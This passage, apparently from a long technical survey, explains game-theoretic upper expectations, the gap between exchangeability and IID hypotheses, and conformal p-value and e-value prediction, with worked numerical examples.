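- A finitary payoff costs no more today than a payoff equal to tomorrow's price for it.
- A payoff that is at least as large on every path costs at least as much.
- If finitary payoffs with a common lower bound converge to a limit on every path, the limit costs no more than the largest value that their prices keep approaching.

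Several upper expectations may satisfy the axioms. T'Joens and colleagues choose the highest, which they call the most conservative, because a lower selling price would reflect information that isn't in the axioms. They prove that there is exactly one highest upper expectation and that it is a version of Shafer and Vovk's. A reader who dislikes the betting game, which in this version allows infinite winnings, can therefore get the same prices by taking the highest upper expectation that satisfies the axioms.

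The last axiom rules out the answer of 1 for the lamp, and it has the weakest behavioural support. T'Joens and colleagues defend it as an idealization in which the limit stands in for the finitary payoffs far along the sequence, so its price should not exceed theirs. That is reasonable, but nobody could enforce it as a commitment. A strict follower of Walley could decline the axiom and keep only finite bets, but would then have almost nothing useful to say about events such as "the lamp ever fails".

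### Agreement with standard probability, and continuity

Standard probability theory handles a range of prices by choosing one distribution from the credal set at every node, computing the expected value of the payoff for the resulting process, and taking the highest value over all choices. T'Joens and colleagues show that this measure-theoretic upper expectation satisfies their five axioms, so it cannot exceed the game-theoretic one. The two are equal for finitary payoffs. If every node has a single exact distribution, they are equal for every payoff that has an ordinary expected value. The 2020 paper left open how far the two agree when prices are imprecise. *Global Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) extended the agreement to payoffs that are bounded below and measurable in the usual sense, which covers most practical cases.

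If payoffs are bounded below and increase towards a limit, the price of the limit equals the limit of the prices. This continuity property extends the bound in Ville's inequality from every fixed horizon to an endless game, which coherence alone would not do.

For decreasing payoffs, continuity holds if each one is finitary, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose Forecaster offers no bets on the lamp, and consider the event that it fails for the first time on some day after day n. This event is possible for every n, and Skeptic has no bets to cover it with, so its upper probability is 1. The events shrink as n grows, and no path belongs to all of them, so their limit is the impossible event, which has upper probability 0.

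Payoffs with unlimited losses cause a separate problem at single nodes. *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* gives a pricing rule that satisfies Shafer and Vovk's axioms but values a payoff that is either 0 or minus infinity at minus infinity. If the loss is capped at any finite amount, the same rule values the payoff at 0. Prices for the whole process can disagree with prices at a node unless an additional continuity axiom excludes such rules.

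### Commitments or claims to be tested

The two theories share their mathematics but interpret a lower probability of 0.65 for the machine differently. In Walley's theory, it means that the subject will pay 0.65 for the ticket. Shafer and Vovk don't claim that Forecaster will pay this price, and they connect prices with the world only through Cournot's principle.

Walley's reading is most useful when someone must decide before there is any record of outcomes. An insurer asked to cover a new type of satellite needs a price today, and may never insure a second one. The theory works out which buying and selling prices her existing commitments oblige her to accept, and lets her decline to trade at prices in between. The testing reading helps her little with a single case unless the price is extreme. But coherence does not make her prices accurate. She could be coherent and certain that the satellite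 will fail, then lose money when it works for twenty years, without violating any requirement of the theory.

The testing interpretation has the advantage that nobody has to believe the prices. They may come from a physical theory, a computer program or a null hypothesis, and Skeptic's winnings still count against them. Testing also applies to a forecaster who improvises. Its weakness is that it can never discredit a forecaster who uses the vacuous model, because she offers no bets worth taking. Walley's coherence doesn't penalize her either, so both interpretations need some further reason to prefer narrow intervals.

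Much of what Walley's theory would need for testing is already in de Cooman and Hermans's paper. Suppose the subject buys N gambles, one after another, at prices she has accepted, and the best and worst payoffs of each differ by at most B. Coherence then requires her to give a lower probability of at least

1 − exp(−Nε²/(4B²))

to the event that her average gain is no worse than −ε. If she buys 400 gambles and loses 0.2B on each on average, an event has happened to which she gave an upper probability of at most exp(−4), or about 0.018. De Cooman and Hermans propose this number as a score for her forecasts. It depends only on her prices at nodes that the process actually visited, as Philip Dawid's prequential principle demands.

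The score behaves like a p-value, so its reciprocal, about 55, is not Skeptic's capital. Walley's theory has no rule that a small score discredits the prices. A subject who wants her prices to serve as claims about the world also has to adopt Cournot's principle.

Shafer and Vovk's theory could guide decisions only if someone were willing to trade at its prices in any amount, which is why Walley measures payoffs in units of utility that keep their value as stakes grow. For the correspondence with Walley's theory to hold, she must also declare in advance which bets she would accept at later nodes. De Cooman and Hermans describe an intermediate position, due to Shafer, Gillett and Scherl, in which a price expresses a subject's belief about whether she could make a lot of money by trading at it, but does not oblige her to trade. Conformal prediction needs no such subject, since it only tests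 exchangeability and nobody has to offer bets at the prices that exchangeability implies.

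## Which upper probabilities underlie conformal prediction?

The exchangeability hypothesis is a set of distributions, which can give the same event very different probabilities. Suppose someone who believes only that the data are exchangeable sells a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens. To avoid an expected loss whichever distribution is true, the seller must charge at least the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives the event, which is called the event's upper exchangeability probability.

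For a fixed number N of observations, we can find the upper exchangeability probability of an event by counting. Every exchangeable distribution is equivalent to filling a bag with N observations at random and then putting them in a uniformly random order. Exchangeability doesn't restrict how the bag is filled, so the event's upper probability is the largest fraction of orderings that fall in the event for any one bag. One example is the event that the last of ten scores is strictly larger than the other nine. If a bag has a single largest score, that score comes last in one tenth of the orderings. If scores tie for largest, the event can't happen. Its upper probability is therefore 1/10.

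### Prediction sets and e-variables

By Cournot's principle, a statistician can reject a hypothesis at level α if an event A happens, provided that A was chosen in advance and has upper probability at most α. Vovk (2026) explains in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* how the same event can be used for prediction. The forecaster now assumes that the hypothesis is true, tries each possible label for the new object, and keeps the labels that do not make A happen. A has probability at most α under every distribution in the hypothesis, so the true label is kept with probability at least 1 − α.

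The earlier example with calibration scores 1, 2, ..., 9 has this form. A candidate label that scores 12 would make the tenth score strictly the largest. That event has upper probability 1/10, so the prediction set at level 0.1 excludes the label. The 90% coverage guarantee is a lower probability, equal to 1 minus the upper probability of A.

A p-variable is train-invariant if reordering the past observations never changes its value. Vovk reports Ilia Nouretdinov's result that for every train-invariant p-variable valid under exchangeability, some conformal predictor gives p-values at least as small. A method can therefore improve on conformal prediction only if it uses the order of the past data or assumes more than exchangeability.

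E-variables replace the event A with a payoff. The payoff's upper expectation, which is its highest expected value under any distribution in the hypothesis, must be at most 1. Under exchangeability, the payoff must therefore average at most 1 over the orderings of every bag. A ticket that pays 10 if the last of ten scores is strictly the largest, and nothing otherwise, meets this condition, with an average of exactly 1 when no scores tie for largest.

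### Three prices for the sequence 1, 0, 1

To compare what different hypotheses and methods can detect, Vovk defines three upper probabilities for events about sequences of N zeros and ones:

- The upper IID probability is the event's highest probability under any IID distribution, which here means N independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.
- The upper exchangeability probability is its highest probability under any exchangeable distribution.
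- The upper conformal probability is the least starting capital from which some conformal test martingale is sure to reach 1 if the event happens. A conformal test martingale is the capital of someone who bets against the claim that successive smoothed conformal p-values are independent and uniform.

The conformal version, like Shafer and Vovk's, defines upper probability as the smallest sufficient stake, but it allows only one kind of bet. Here "sure" means with probability one over the random numbers that break ties between scores.

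If a coin lands 1 with probability p, three independent tosses come out as 1, 0, 1 with probability p²(1 − p). This is largest at p = 2/3, so the upper IID probability of the sequence is 4/27, or about 0.148. Under exchangeability, the sequence is possible only if the bag of observations holds two 1s and one 0. That bag has three equally likely orderings, so the upper exchangeability probability is 1/3.

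The upper conformal probability is also 1/3. The bettor uses each observation as its own nonconformity score and starts with a capital of 1/3:

1. The first p-value is uniform whatever the first observation is, so he keeps his money. His capital is multiplied by 1.
2. He stakes everything on the second p-value being at least 1/2. A uniform p-value does this half the time, so a win doubles his money. After 1, 0, the older score is larger than the new one, and the p-value is (1 + θ)/2, where θ is the tie-breaking number between 0 and 1. He wins and holds 2/3.
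3. He stakes everything on the third p-value being at most 2/3, and a win multiplies his money by 3/2. In 1, 0, 1, no score is larger than the last and two are equal to it, so the p-value is 2θ/3. He wins again and holds 1.

The bettor must start with at least 1/3, because his bets are fair when two 1s and a 0 are randomly shuffled, and he must hold at least 1 in one of the three equally likely orders.

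The bettor stakes money only on p-values, so he isn't quite betting on the sequence itself. If the second observation had been another 1, the two scores would have tied, the second p-value would have been θ, and he would still have won that bet half the time.

The IID figure is lower because it also includes the probability of the bag's contents. The coin that makes 1, 0, 1 most likely produces two 1s and a 0, in some order, with probability 4/9. Each of the three orders is equally likely, so the sequence has probability 4/9 × 1/3 = 4/27. Vovk generalizes this to e-variables by proving that every e-variable for IID data is the product of an e-variable for exchangeability and an e-variable for IID data that ignores order. For example, a ticket's payoff of 27/4 on the sequence 1, 0, 1 is the product of 3 for the order and 9/4 for the bag.

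### How far apart the three can be

For every event about binary sequences of length N, Vovk proves two pairs of inequalities:

upper IID ≤ upper exchangeability ≤ 1.5√N × upper IID

upper exchangeability ≤ upper conformal ≤ N × upper exchangeability

The factor 1.5√N arises because exchangeability allows the bag to contain whatever number of 1s makes the event most probable, while coin tosses produce that number only by chance. Even with the best coin for the event, the number of 1s varies over a range whose width grows like √N. For example, the probability of exactly 500 ones in 1,000 tosses is at most about 0.025, but an exchangeable distribution can give this event probability 1.

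The factor N arises because the bettor doesn't know the bag in advance. Suppose the event is "1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0". Its upper exchangeability probability is still 1/3, since each of the two relevant bags has one favourable ordering out of three. The data can come from only one bag, but the bettor has to prepare for both. With the observations as scores, 1, 0, 1 gives a second p-value above 1/2 and a third below 2/3, while 0, 1, 0 gives a second below 1/2 and a third above 1/3. These two combinations are disjoint, and each has probability 1/3 for uniform p-values, so covering both requires a stake of 2/3. No other choice of scores reduces this stake. Vovk's proof gets the factor N by giving each sequence in the event its own bettor and adding up their stakes.

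| Event | Upper IID | Upper exchangeability | Upper conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 99 zeros, then a 1 | 0.0037 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Exactly 500 ones in 1,000 | 0.025 | 1 | 1 |

Vovk intends these inequalities to show that a tester gives up little by using only conformal test martingales. The method should be able to succeed wherever some other test can. If someone names in advance an event with a tiny upper IID probability, there should be a conformal test martingale that grows large when the event happens. Vovk doesn't try to prove that any particular martingale is optimal. The hypothesis is too large and nobody has specified an alternative, so the optimization problem isn't well defined.

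The two upper bounds together give a factor of 1.5N√N, which is about 47,000 for 1,000 observations. With that many observations, an event with an upper IID probability of one in a million has an upper conformal probability of at most 0.047, so some conformal bettor can multiply his money by about 21. If the upper IID probability is one in a thousand, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Vovk calls the accuracy of these results "far from meaningful in practice".

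The results look better on the logarithmic scale that Andrei Kolmogorov used in his work on random sequences, where evidence is the logarithm of an improbability. A factor of 47,000 is about 15.5 bits, while 1,000 binary observations can provide up to about 1,000 bits of evidence. Kolmogorov was content to ignore differences of about 15 bits, but a statistician cannot ignore them when working at the 1% level, which is less than 7 bits.

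### Infinite sequences and de Finetti's theorem

The gap between IID and exchangeability disappears for infinite sequences. Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable distribution on infinite sequences is a mixture of IID distributions. For example, suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one 80%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. The tosses are exchangeable but not IID, because a head on the first toss makes a head on the second more likely. But all the tosses come from one coin, so no one can tell from the sequence that the bag held a second coin.

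The probability of an event under a mixture of IID distributions is an average of its probabilities under those distributions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The upper exchangeability probability therefore cannot exceed the upper IID probability, and it cannot be smaller because IID distributions are exchangeable. Since the two hypotheses have the same upper probabilities, they also have the same tests, prediction sets, p-variables and e-variables. The theorem needs a mild technical condition on the space of observations. Vovk notes that this condition holds for every space known to matter in applied science.

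Not everyone accepts that two hypotheses are the same if no test can separate them. Vovk finds it compelling that assuming a set of distributions is equivalent to assuming the set with all its mixtures added, but mentions a reviewer who did not share this intuition. The equivalence is hard to deny under Cournot's principle, because a hypothesis can be tested only through events of small upper probability, and adding mixtures leaves all upper probabilities unchanged.

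### The gap for finite sequences

Kolmogorov objected that nobody observes an infinite sequence. If the number of observations is fixed, de Finetti's theorem fails, and the two hypotheses can differ greatly.

Suppose a music player has seven songs and plays seven tracks. Let A be the event that all seven tracks are different. If the player shuffles the list and plays it through, the order is exchangeable and A is certain, so the upper exchangeability probability of A is 1. If the player instead picks each track independently, with the same probabilities each time, A is most likely when all songs are equally likely. Its probability is then 7!/7⁷, or about 0.006, which is the upper IID probability. In general, the event that N observations are all different and all lie in a given list of N values has upper exchangeability probability 1 and upper IID probability N!/N^N, which shrinks roughly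 like e^(−N). For N = 18, the upper IID probability is below the "5 sigma" level, about one in three million, that particle physicists require before they announce a discovery.

Vovk proves that no event about N observations has a larger ratio between the two upper probabilities than this one. But if each observation can take only K values, the largest ratio grows only like N^((K−1)/2) as N grows, which for binary data is the √N already seen. Images and documents have so many possible values that the exponential rate is usually the relevant one.

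A weaker form of de Finetti's theorem holds for finite sequences. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that if an exchangeable sequence is the start of a much longer exchangeable sequence, it is nearly a mixture of IID sequences. For example, seven tracks from a shuffled list of a million songs are almost indistinguishable from seven independent choices. The seven-song player is so different from an IID source because it runs out of songs.

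The same reasoning applies when data arrive one at a time with no fixed stopping point. Exchangeability at every possible length then amounts to exchangeability of an infinite sequence, and so to IID. Successive smoothed p-values are then independent, so the errors of conformal prediction are also independent, and the proportion of errors converges to α.

### Can a forecaster gain by assuming IID?

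Exchangeability is much weaker than IID for finite sequences, so one might expect conformal prediction to be very inefficient when the data are IID. The seven songs seem to confirm this. Suppose six different songs have played, and a forecaster who assumes IID wants a prediction set for the next. She can use A as her improbable event and exclude the one song not yet heard, because playing it would complete the set of seven. Her prediction set has coverage of at least 99.4% for IID data. A conformal predictor with seven observations can't exclude any song at a significance level below 1/7, because its p-values are never smaller than that.

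The advantage is mostly illusory. If the player is IID, the probability of six different tracks in a row is at most 4.3%. Her method therefore excludes a song only after a sequence that casts doubt on her IID assumption, and if the player is in fact shuffling, the excluded song is the one that comes next. Vovk concludes that the difference between the two hypotheses affects prediction only when the data are untypical of IID data.

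Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Alexander Gammerman proved the first theorem of this kind in 2003 and therefore called conformal prediction universal. They used the algorithmic theory of randomness, whose results hold only up to unspecified constants. Kolmogorov guessed that such constants might be hundreds of bits, and a hundred bits corresponds to a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in a p-value. Vovk later proved versions with explicit constants for classification, where the number of possible labels is finite.

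Take any train-invariant rule that gives each candidate label an e-value E, valid for IID data. Vovk constructs a conformal e-predictor, which gives each label an e-value E′ that is valid under exchangeability, such that for every false label

E′ ≥ E / (2.718 × (number of labels − 1) × G).

G is an e-value against the hypothesis that the data with the correct label are IID. If they are IID, G is 20 or more with probability at most 0.05. With two labels and G = 1, a false label with an e-value of 100 under the IID rule has an e-value of at least 37 under the conformal rule. With ten labels, this guaranteed minimum drops to about 4.

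The number 2.718 is e, the base of natural logarithms. Assuming IID adds only evidence about the bag, so the IID rule can gain only if one wrong label makes the bag look unusual. Suppose we replace each label in n + 1 IID observations with a wrong one, independently and with probability 1/(n + 1). The altered data are still IID, so an e-variable for the bag still has expected value at most 1. Exactly one label changes with probability at least 1/e, so the average e-value of a bag with one wrong label has expected value at most e.

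The theorem for p-values has another loss, because its proof converts p-values to e-values and back. Fix a number δ between 0 and 1. For every train-invariant IID rule with p-values P, there is a conformal predictor whose p-values P′ satisfy, for every false label,

P′ ≤ (2.718 × (number of labels − 1) / δ) × G × P^(1−δ).

With two labels, G = 1 and δ = 0.1, an IID p-value of 0.0001 guarantees a conformal p-value of at most 0.007. But for an IID p-value of 0.01, the bound is 0.43, and no choice of δ brings it below 0.34. At the usual significance levels, the theorem does not show that a conformal predictor would exclude the false label.

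If the data do not look IID, G may be large and the guarantee is lost. If the IID rule is not train-invariant, the conversion introduces a further factor equal to the number of labels minus 1, and a second factor like G. Vovk considers train-invariance natural, since the order of IID data carries no information. But he shows that the factor for the number of labels cannot be much improved, because with enough labels, a false label can encode all the other labels in the bag, which would be an extraordinary coincidence in IID data.

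The classification bound gives no information about regression, which has infinitely many labels. *Set and functional prediction* (Vovk, 2025) instead averages over wrong labels drawn at random from any distribution, which may depend on the test observation and its true label. For a train-invariant IID rule, the average of E/E′ over the wrong labels is then at most 2.718 × G. The conformal rule does not depend on the distribution of wrong labels. However, it may do badly on particular labels, and Vovk describes the resulting bound for the end of a prediction interval as very weak.

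The constant in this theorem is the best possible. After 99 zeros in a row, an IID rule can give the label 1 an e-value of about 270, while the largest possible under exchangeability is 100. These are the reciprocals of the upper probabilities 0.0037 and 0.010 in the table. But a prediction set at level 0.01 excludes the label 1 in both cases. According to Vovk, it is still an open question whether any IID method can turn such gains in e-value into usefully smaller prediction sets.

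### Is conformal prediction an imprecise-probability method?

The work on these three upper probabilities began as a poster at the 2019 International Symposium on Imprecise Probabilities. The exchangeability hypothesis can be described in that field's terms. The set of exchangeable distributions is a credal set in Walley's sense, the largest probability that any of them gives an event is the event's upper probability, and coverage is a lower probability. But conformal prediction does not produce interval forecasts, such as a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 that a digit is a 7, as one might expect an imprecise-probability method to do. Exchangeability alone could not support such forecasts.

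For example, after 99 zeros, Walley's method would forecast the next observation by updating every exchangeable distribution on those zeros. One of these distributions randomly orders 99 zeros and a single 1, so it now makes a 1 certain, while another produces only zeros and makes a 0 certain. The probability of a 1 therefore ranges from 0 to 1, so the forecast is vacuous. But a conformal predictor that uses the observations as scores gives the label 1 a p-value of 1/100 and excludes it at level 0.01.

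There is no contradiction, because the distribution that makes a 1 certain after the 99 zeros gave those zeros a probability of only 1/100. The conformal guarantee limits the probability, in advance, of the whole sequence of 99 zeros and then a 1, but not the probability of a 1 once the zeros have been seen.

One also cannot compute the upper probability of a sequence by working backwards from forecasts of single observations. Those forecasts are vacuous after every history, so the sequence 1, 0, 1 would get an upper probability of 1 instead of 1/3. As in the urn example, the calculation combines distributions that cannot all hold at once, because it uses a different bag at each step.

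Vovk also makes a narrower use of upper probabilities than Walley does. Walley's subject needs both upper and lower probabilities, but Vovk remarks that he never needs the lower ones in his work on testing. Exchangeability does not set a price for bets on the next observation, but it makes the next smoothed p-value uniform whatever the earlier p-values were, so Vovk's bettor faces one exact price, rather than a range, for every bet on that p-value.

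## What is a conformal e-predictor, and what does it gain and cost?

A conformal e-predictor assigns each candidate label an e-value, valid under exchangeability, that measures the evidence against that label. Vovk's theorems compare the best such rules with rules that assume IID data. To make predictions, a user must choose a particular rule and wants to know how large its prediction sets will be.

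### Scores that average at most 1

The definition that Vovk (2020) gives in *Conformal e-prediction* starts with a rule that assigns a score to every observation in a sequence. The scores must meet three conditions:

- No score is negative.
- The average of the scores is at most 1.
- Reordering the observations reorders the scores in the same way.

To test a candidate label, the user pairs it with the new object, adds the pair to the n past observations, and scores all n + 1. The score of the new observation is the candidate's e-value.

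The proof of validity takes two steps:

1. Given the bag of n + 1 observations, exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to come last. The expected value of the last score is therefore the average of all the scores, which is at most 1.
2. This is true for every bag, so the expected value over all bags is also at most 1.

A rule whose scores average less than 1 gives weaker evidence than it could, because scaling the scores up to an average of 1 would make every e-value larger while keeping it valid.

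### Support vectors and mean ratios

Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described a predictor of this kind in 1998, before conformal prediction in its present form existed. They built it on the support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary between two classes of data. The boundary depends only on the observations nearest to it or on its wrong side, which are called support vectors. The e-value of a candidate label is

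e = (n + 1) / (number of support vectors)

if the new observation is itself a support vector, and 0 if it is not. For example, if 40 of 1,000 observations are support vectors, each of the 40 has a score of 25 and the rest have 0, so the average is exactly 1. An e-value of 25 is enough to exclude a label at level 0.05. But the rule is crude, since an observation just inside the critical zone gets the same score as one far on the wrong side. It is also slow, because the user must train a new machine for every candidate label of every new object.

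A more flexible construction takes any nonnegative nonconformity score and divides it by the mean score. If the candidate's score is s and the calibration scores add up to S, then

e = s / (mean of all n + 1 scores) = (n + 1)s / (S + s).

If every score is zero, the rule sets every e-value to 1. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (Koning and van Meer, 2026) credits this formula to the early version of Vovk's paper and lists three later independent rediscoveries. It also reports a proof by Koning that no other form of conformal e-value is admissible, meaning that any other form wastes evidence. The choice of score, which is left to the user, matters far more than it does for p-values. Squaring every score leaves the ranks, and so the p-values, unchanged, but it changes the ratio of each score to the mean.

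### Ordinary, studentized and deleted scores

Many scores compare an observation with a group, and the user must choose whether to include the observation in that group. Vovk (2026), in *Aggregation in conformal e-classification*, takes the names for these two options from regression analysis. An ordinary score includes the observation, and a deleted score leaves it out. Vovk also tries an intermediate version that gives the observation half weight. He says its only resemblance to studentized residuals in regression is that it lies between the ordinary and deleted versions.

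His examples have no objects, so each observation is a label. The score is the estimated odds against that label, based on how often it occurs in the comparison group, with 0.5 added to each label's count so that no estimate is zero. Suppose the possible labels are a, b and c, the past data are eight a's and one b, and the candidate is c. For the deleted score, the comparison group is the nine past observations. None of them is a c, so the estimated probability of c is 0.5/10.5 and the odds against it are 20 to 1. For the ordinary score, the group also includes the candidate, so c occurs once in ten observations and the odds fall to about 6.7 to 1. After division by the mean score, the e-value against c is 4.6 in the deleted version and 4.1 in the ordinary one, while the e-value against the common label a is 0.11 and 0.25 respectively. The deleted version therefore separates plausible from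 implausible labels more sharply.

P-values are the same for all the variants in this setting. Vovk compares e-values by averaging the logarithms of those that a predictor gives to false labels, and a higher average is better. He simulated training sets of 12,000 labels, with 10 or 100 possible labels, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. Deleted scores did much better than ordinary ones, and the intermediate version fell between them. With only two possible labels, the difference almost vanished. Vovk has no theoretical explanation for the advantage of deleted scores.

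### How much larger are the prediction sets?

The calibration scores 1, 2, ..., 9 from the earlier example add up to 45, so a candidate with score s has the e-value 10s/(45 + s). A score of 12 gives 2.1, and a score of 12,000 gives 9.96. These two candidates have the same p-value but different e-values, though no e-value here can reach 10.

A prediction set at level α excludes the labels with an e-value of 1/α or more. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, solve the condition for s. The excluded scores are those with

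s ≥ S / ((n + 1)α − 1),

provided that (n + 1)α is greater than 1. At level 0.2 the cut-off is 45/(2 − 1) = 45. The p-value rule at the same level excludes every score above 8, since a score between 8 and 9 already has a p-value of 2/10. If the scores are distances from a predicted value of 50, the p-value rule returns the interval from 42 to 58, and the mean-ratio rule returns everything between 5 and 95. At level 0.1 the p-value rule excludes scores above 9. The mean-ratio rule would need an e-value of 10, so it excludes nothing.

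More calibration data may not make the mean-ratio rule as strict as the p-value rule. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. With a very large calibration set, their mean is about 5. At level 0.1, the mean-ratio rule then excludes a candidate only if it scores at least about 50, while the p-value rule excludes scores above about 9.

The sets are large because the rule relies on Markov's inequality, which is exact only for a ticket that pays either 1/α or nothing. At level 0.2, the mean-ratio rule could miss the true label 20% of the time only if two of the ten scores were equal and the other eight were zero. Real scores are seldom so lopsided. If the bag holds 1, 2, ..., 9 and 12, no score is close to five times the mean, so the rule never excludes the true label. Users who asked for 80% coverage get nearly 100% from such data, but with wide intervals.

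Some of this cost comes from the choice of score. Raising the scores to a power before dividing by their mean concentrates the payoff on the strangest observations:

| Rule | Scores excluded at level 0.2 | E-value of a score of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | above 8 | – |
| Mean ratio | 45 or more | 2.1 |
| Mean ratio of squares | 16.9 or more | 3.4 |
| Mean ratio of fifth powers | 10.4 or more | 6.7 |

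The user must choose the power before seeing the data. A high power also reduces the e-values of candidates with middling scores. For example, a score of 5 has an e-value of 1 under the plain mean ratio and 0.25 with fifth powers.

At the extreme, the e-value is all-or-nothing. If the two highest of the ten scores get an e-value of 5 and the others get 0, the average is 1 and the prediction set at level 0.2 is the same as the p-value rule's. Koning and van Meer show that this all-or-nothing form is the best choice for a level fixed in advance. Classical conformal prediction then minimizes the expected size of the set, as long as its score ranks possible outcomes by their estimated probability density and that estimate is right. They conclude that e-values play no fundamental role in classical prediction sets. P-values are the better choice for a user who will only ever want a 90% set.

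Randomization can also remove the slack in Markov's inequality. Koning and van Meer draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and exclude a label if its e-value is at least U/α. A label with an e-value of 2.1 is then excluded at level 0.2 with probability 0.42, and the coverage guarantee still holds on average over U. They advise against this unless someone needs a yes-or-no set, because the answer would depend partly on a random draw unrelated to the data.

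### Why p-values replaced e-values

The 1999 paper that introduced conformal prediction discussed both kinds of predictor, but the field soon stopped using e-values. Vovk gives two main reasons. First, the guarantee for p-values means simply that a prediction set has probability at most α of making an error. Second, the guarantee for e-values is stronger, but restating it as an error probability requires Markov's inequality, which weakens it considerably.

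The other reason was a 2002 theorem that smoothed conformal predictors make their errors independently. Without independence, a method with a 5% error probability could be wrong every time with probability 0.05 and right every time otherwise.

Successive conformal e-values are not independent, as Vovk shows with a fair coin. Each toss is its own score, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If nine tosses have produced two heads, the next e-value is 10/3 for heads and 0 for tails, so its expected value given the past is 1.67. With seven heads instead of two, the expected value is 0.625. The average over all possible pasts is 1, as validity requires, but someone who has seen the earlier tosses can tell whether the next e-value has an expected value above or below 1.

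Vovk proves a partial substitute for independence. For IID data and a predictor whose e-values never exceed some bound C, the probability that the first N e-values of the true labels average 1 + ε or more is at most

exp(−2ε²N/C²).

For example, if no e-value exceeds 10, the average e-value over 1,000 predictions reaches 1.5 with probability at most 0.007. The user can enforce this limit by capping the scores, which can only lower their average.

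Vovk has changed his view of the move to p-values. In the first draft of his paper, posted in January 2020, he treated it as a clear improvement, with important advantages and no obvious drawbacks. In the journal version, *Conformal e-prediction* (2025), he says only that p-values "seemed" to have the advantage, and he credits e-values with strengths of their own. He still grants that p-values are clearly better in some respects, but claims that e-values can often imitate them there, "more or less successfully".

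Work on e-prediction has grown since then. An appendix to *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding* (2026) contains perhaps the simplest useful predictor of all. Before seeing the data, the user spreads a probability of 1 over the labels, with more on the labels that he hopes to exclude. The e-value against a label is its share of this probability divided by

(number of past occurrences + 1) / (number of past observations + 1).

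After 99 zeros, a user who had put one half on each label has an e-value of 50 against label 1 and 0.5 against label 0. Putting everything on label 1 would have given an e-value of 100 against it, the most that exchangeability allows.

### Averaging over data splits

E-values first came back because they allow better use of the data. In split conformal prediction, neither training nor calibration uses all of it. Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*, proposed a compromise that divides the data into K equal parts, called folds. Each fold in turn is used for calibration while the algorithm trains on the others, and the K resulting p-values are in effect averaged. Vovk had no proof that the result was valid and relied on tests with Spambase, a standard collection of data about emails.

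The average of several p-values is not always a p-value. For example, let P be uniform between 0 and 1. Let P′ equal 0.1 − P when P is at most 0.1, and equal P otherwise. Then P′ is also uniform, so both are exact p-variables. But their average equals 0.05 whenever P is at most 0.1, which happens 10% of the time. A test that rejects when the average is at most 0.05 therefore has an error rate of 10%. Doubling the average always restores validity, and this example shows that no smaller factor is enough. The jackknife+, a related method, has a similar factor of 2 that cannot be removed in general.

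Averages of e-values need no such correction, so cross-conformal e-prediction keeps the full guarantee. The gain is mainly in what can be proved, because cross-conformal p-values usually behave in experiments as if no factor of 2 were needed. Vovk cites violations mainly where the method involves excessive randomization.

In Vovk's simulations with 12,000 training labels, more folds gave better predictions for p-values. For e-values, the best number of folds was 3 with 10 possible labels and 10 with 100 labels, because a larger set of labels takes more data to learn and leaves less for calibration. With two labels, learning took so little data that reversing the roles of the folds helped. Training on one fold out of 20 and calibrating on the other 19 worked visibly better than splitting the data in half.

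The average of e-values from any collection of splits is valid, so the splits need not be folds. Vovk therefore proposes splitting the data at random many times, in a proportion the user chooses, and averaging the e-values. A user who doesn't know a good proportion can draw it at random too. When a sensible proportion is known, Vovk recommends repeated random splits over folds, although folds did slightly better for the same number of repetitions.

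Averaging also makes the result depend less on how the data happen to be split. In one simulated data set, Vovk split the data 1,000 times and computed the e-value against the rarest of ten labels, which had a probability of about 0.00008. The e-values fell into two clusters, one above 800 and one below, and their average lay between them. An analyst who used a single split could have got a value from either cluster. The e-value from the most favourable split cannot be reported in place of the average, for the same reason that the highest capital so far is not an e-value.

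Part of the measured improvement may be an artefact of scoring predictors by logarithms, as Vovk does. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the averaged e-value scores higher than the splits do on average whenever they disagree. For example, if two splits give e-values of 4 and 100, their average is 52, but the average of their logarithms is the logarithm of only 20. Vovk leaves open whether this gain is real in any other sense, and regards the added stability as the indisputable benefit.

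### Levels chosen after seeing the data

Ordinary coverage requires the user to fix α in advance. Gauthier and colleagues describe a physician whose 99% prediction set contains seven diagnoses. The 98% set contains three and would be far more useful, but the physician cannot switch to it after seeing both sets and still claim the coverage guarantee.

With e-values the physician can switch, under a modified guarantee. Write α̃ for a level that may depend on the data in any way. The guarantee is

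𝔼[ Pr(the set misses the true label | α̃) / α̃ ] ≤ 1.

The miss rate among all cases that receive a given level, divided by that level, is at most 1 on average over the levels actually used. If the level is always the same, this reduces to ordinary coverage.

The guarantee holds because the set at level α̃ misses the true label only if that label's e-value is at least 1/α̃. The ratio that equals 1/α̃ when the set misses and 0 otherwise therefore never exceeds that e-value. Since the e-value has expected value at most 1, so does the ratio, however α̃ is chosen. The argument fails for p-values. If the level always equals the true label's p-value p, the set always misses that label, and the expected ratio is the expected value of 1/p, which is above 1.

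Koning and van Meer warn that the guarantee does not hold for each level separately. Suppose a clinic issues 99% sets in a tenth of its cases and 90% sets in the rest. If the 90% sets never miss, the guarantee allows the 99% sets to miss 10% of the time, because 0.1 × (0.10/0.01) = 1. In general, sets at level α that make up a fraction q of all cases can have a miss rate of up to α/q. Ordinary coverage has the same weakness, since a fixed 99% set may also miss in 10% of some tenth of the cases. But a user who sees "99%" attached to one particular case is more likely to think the number describes that case.

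The guarantee does not limit the overall miss rate to the average level either. Suppose half the cases get a level of 0.01 and never miss, and the other half get a level of 0.1 and miss 20% of the time. The ratios of miss rate to level are 0 and 2, which average 1, as the guarantee allows. The overall miss rate is 10%, but the average level is 5.5%. This example contradicts Koning and van Meer's description of their guarantee as stronger than a bound on the overall miss rate by the average level.

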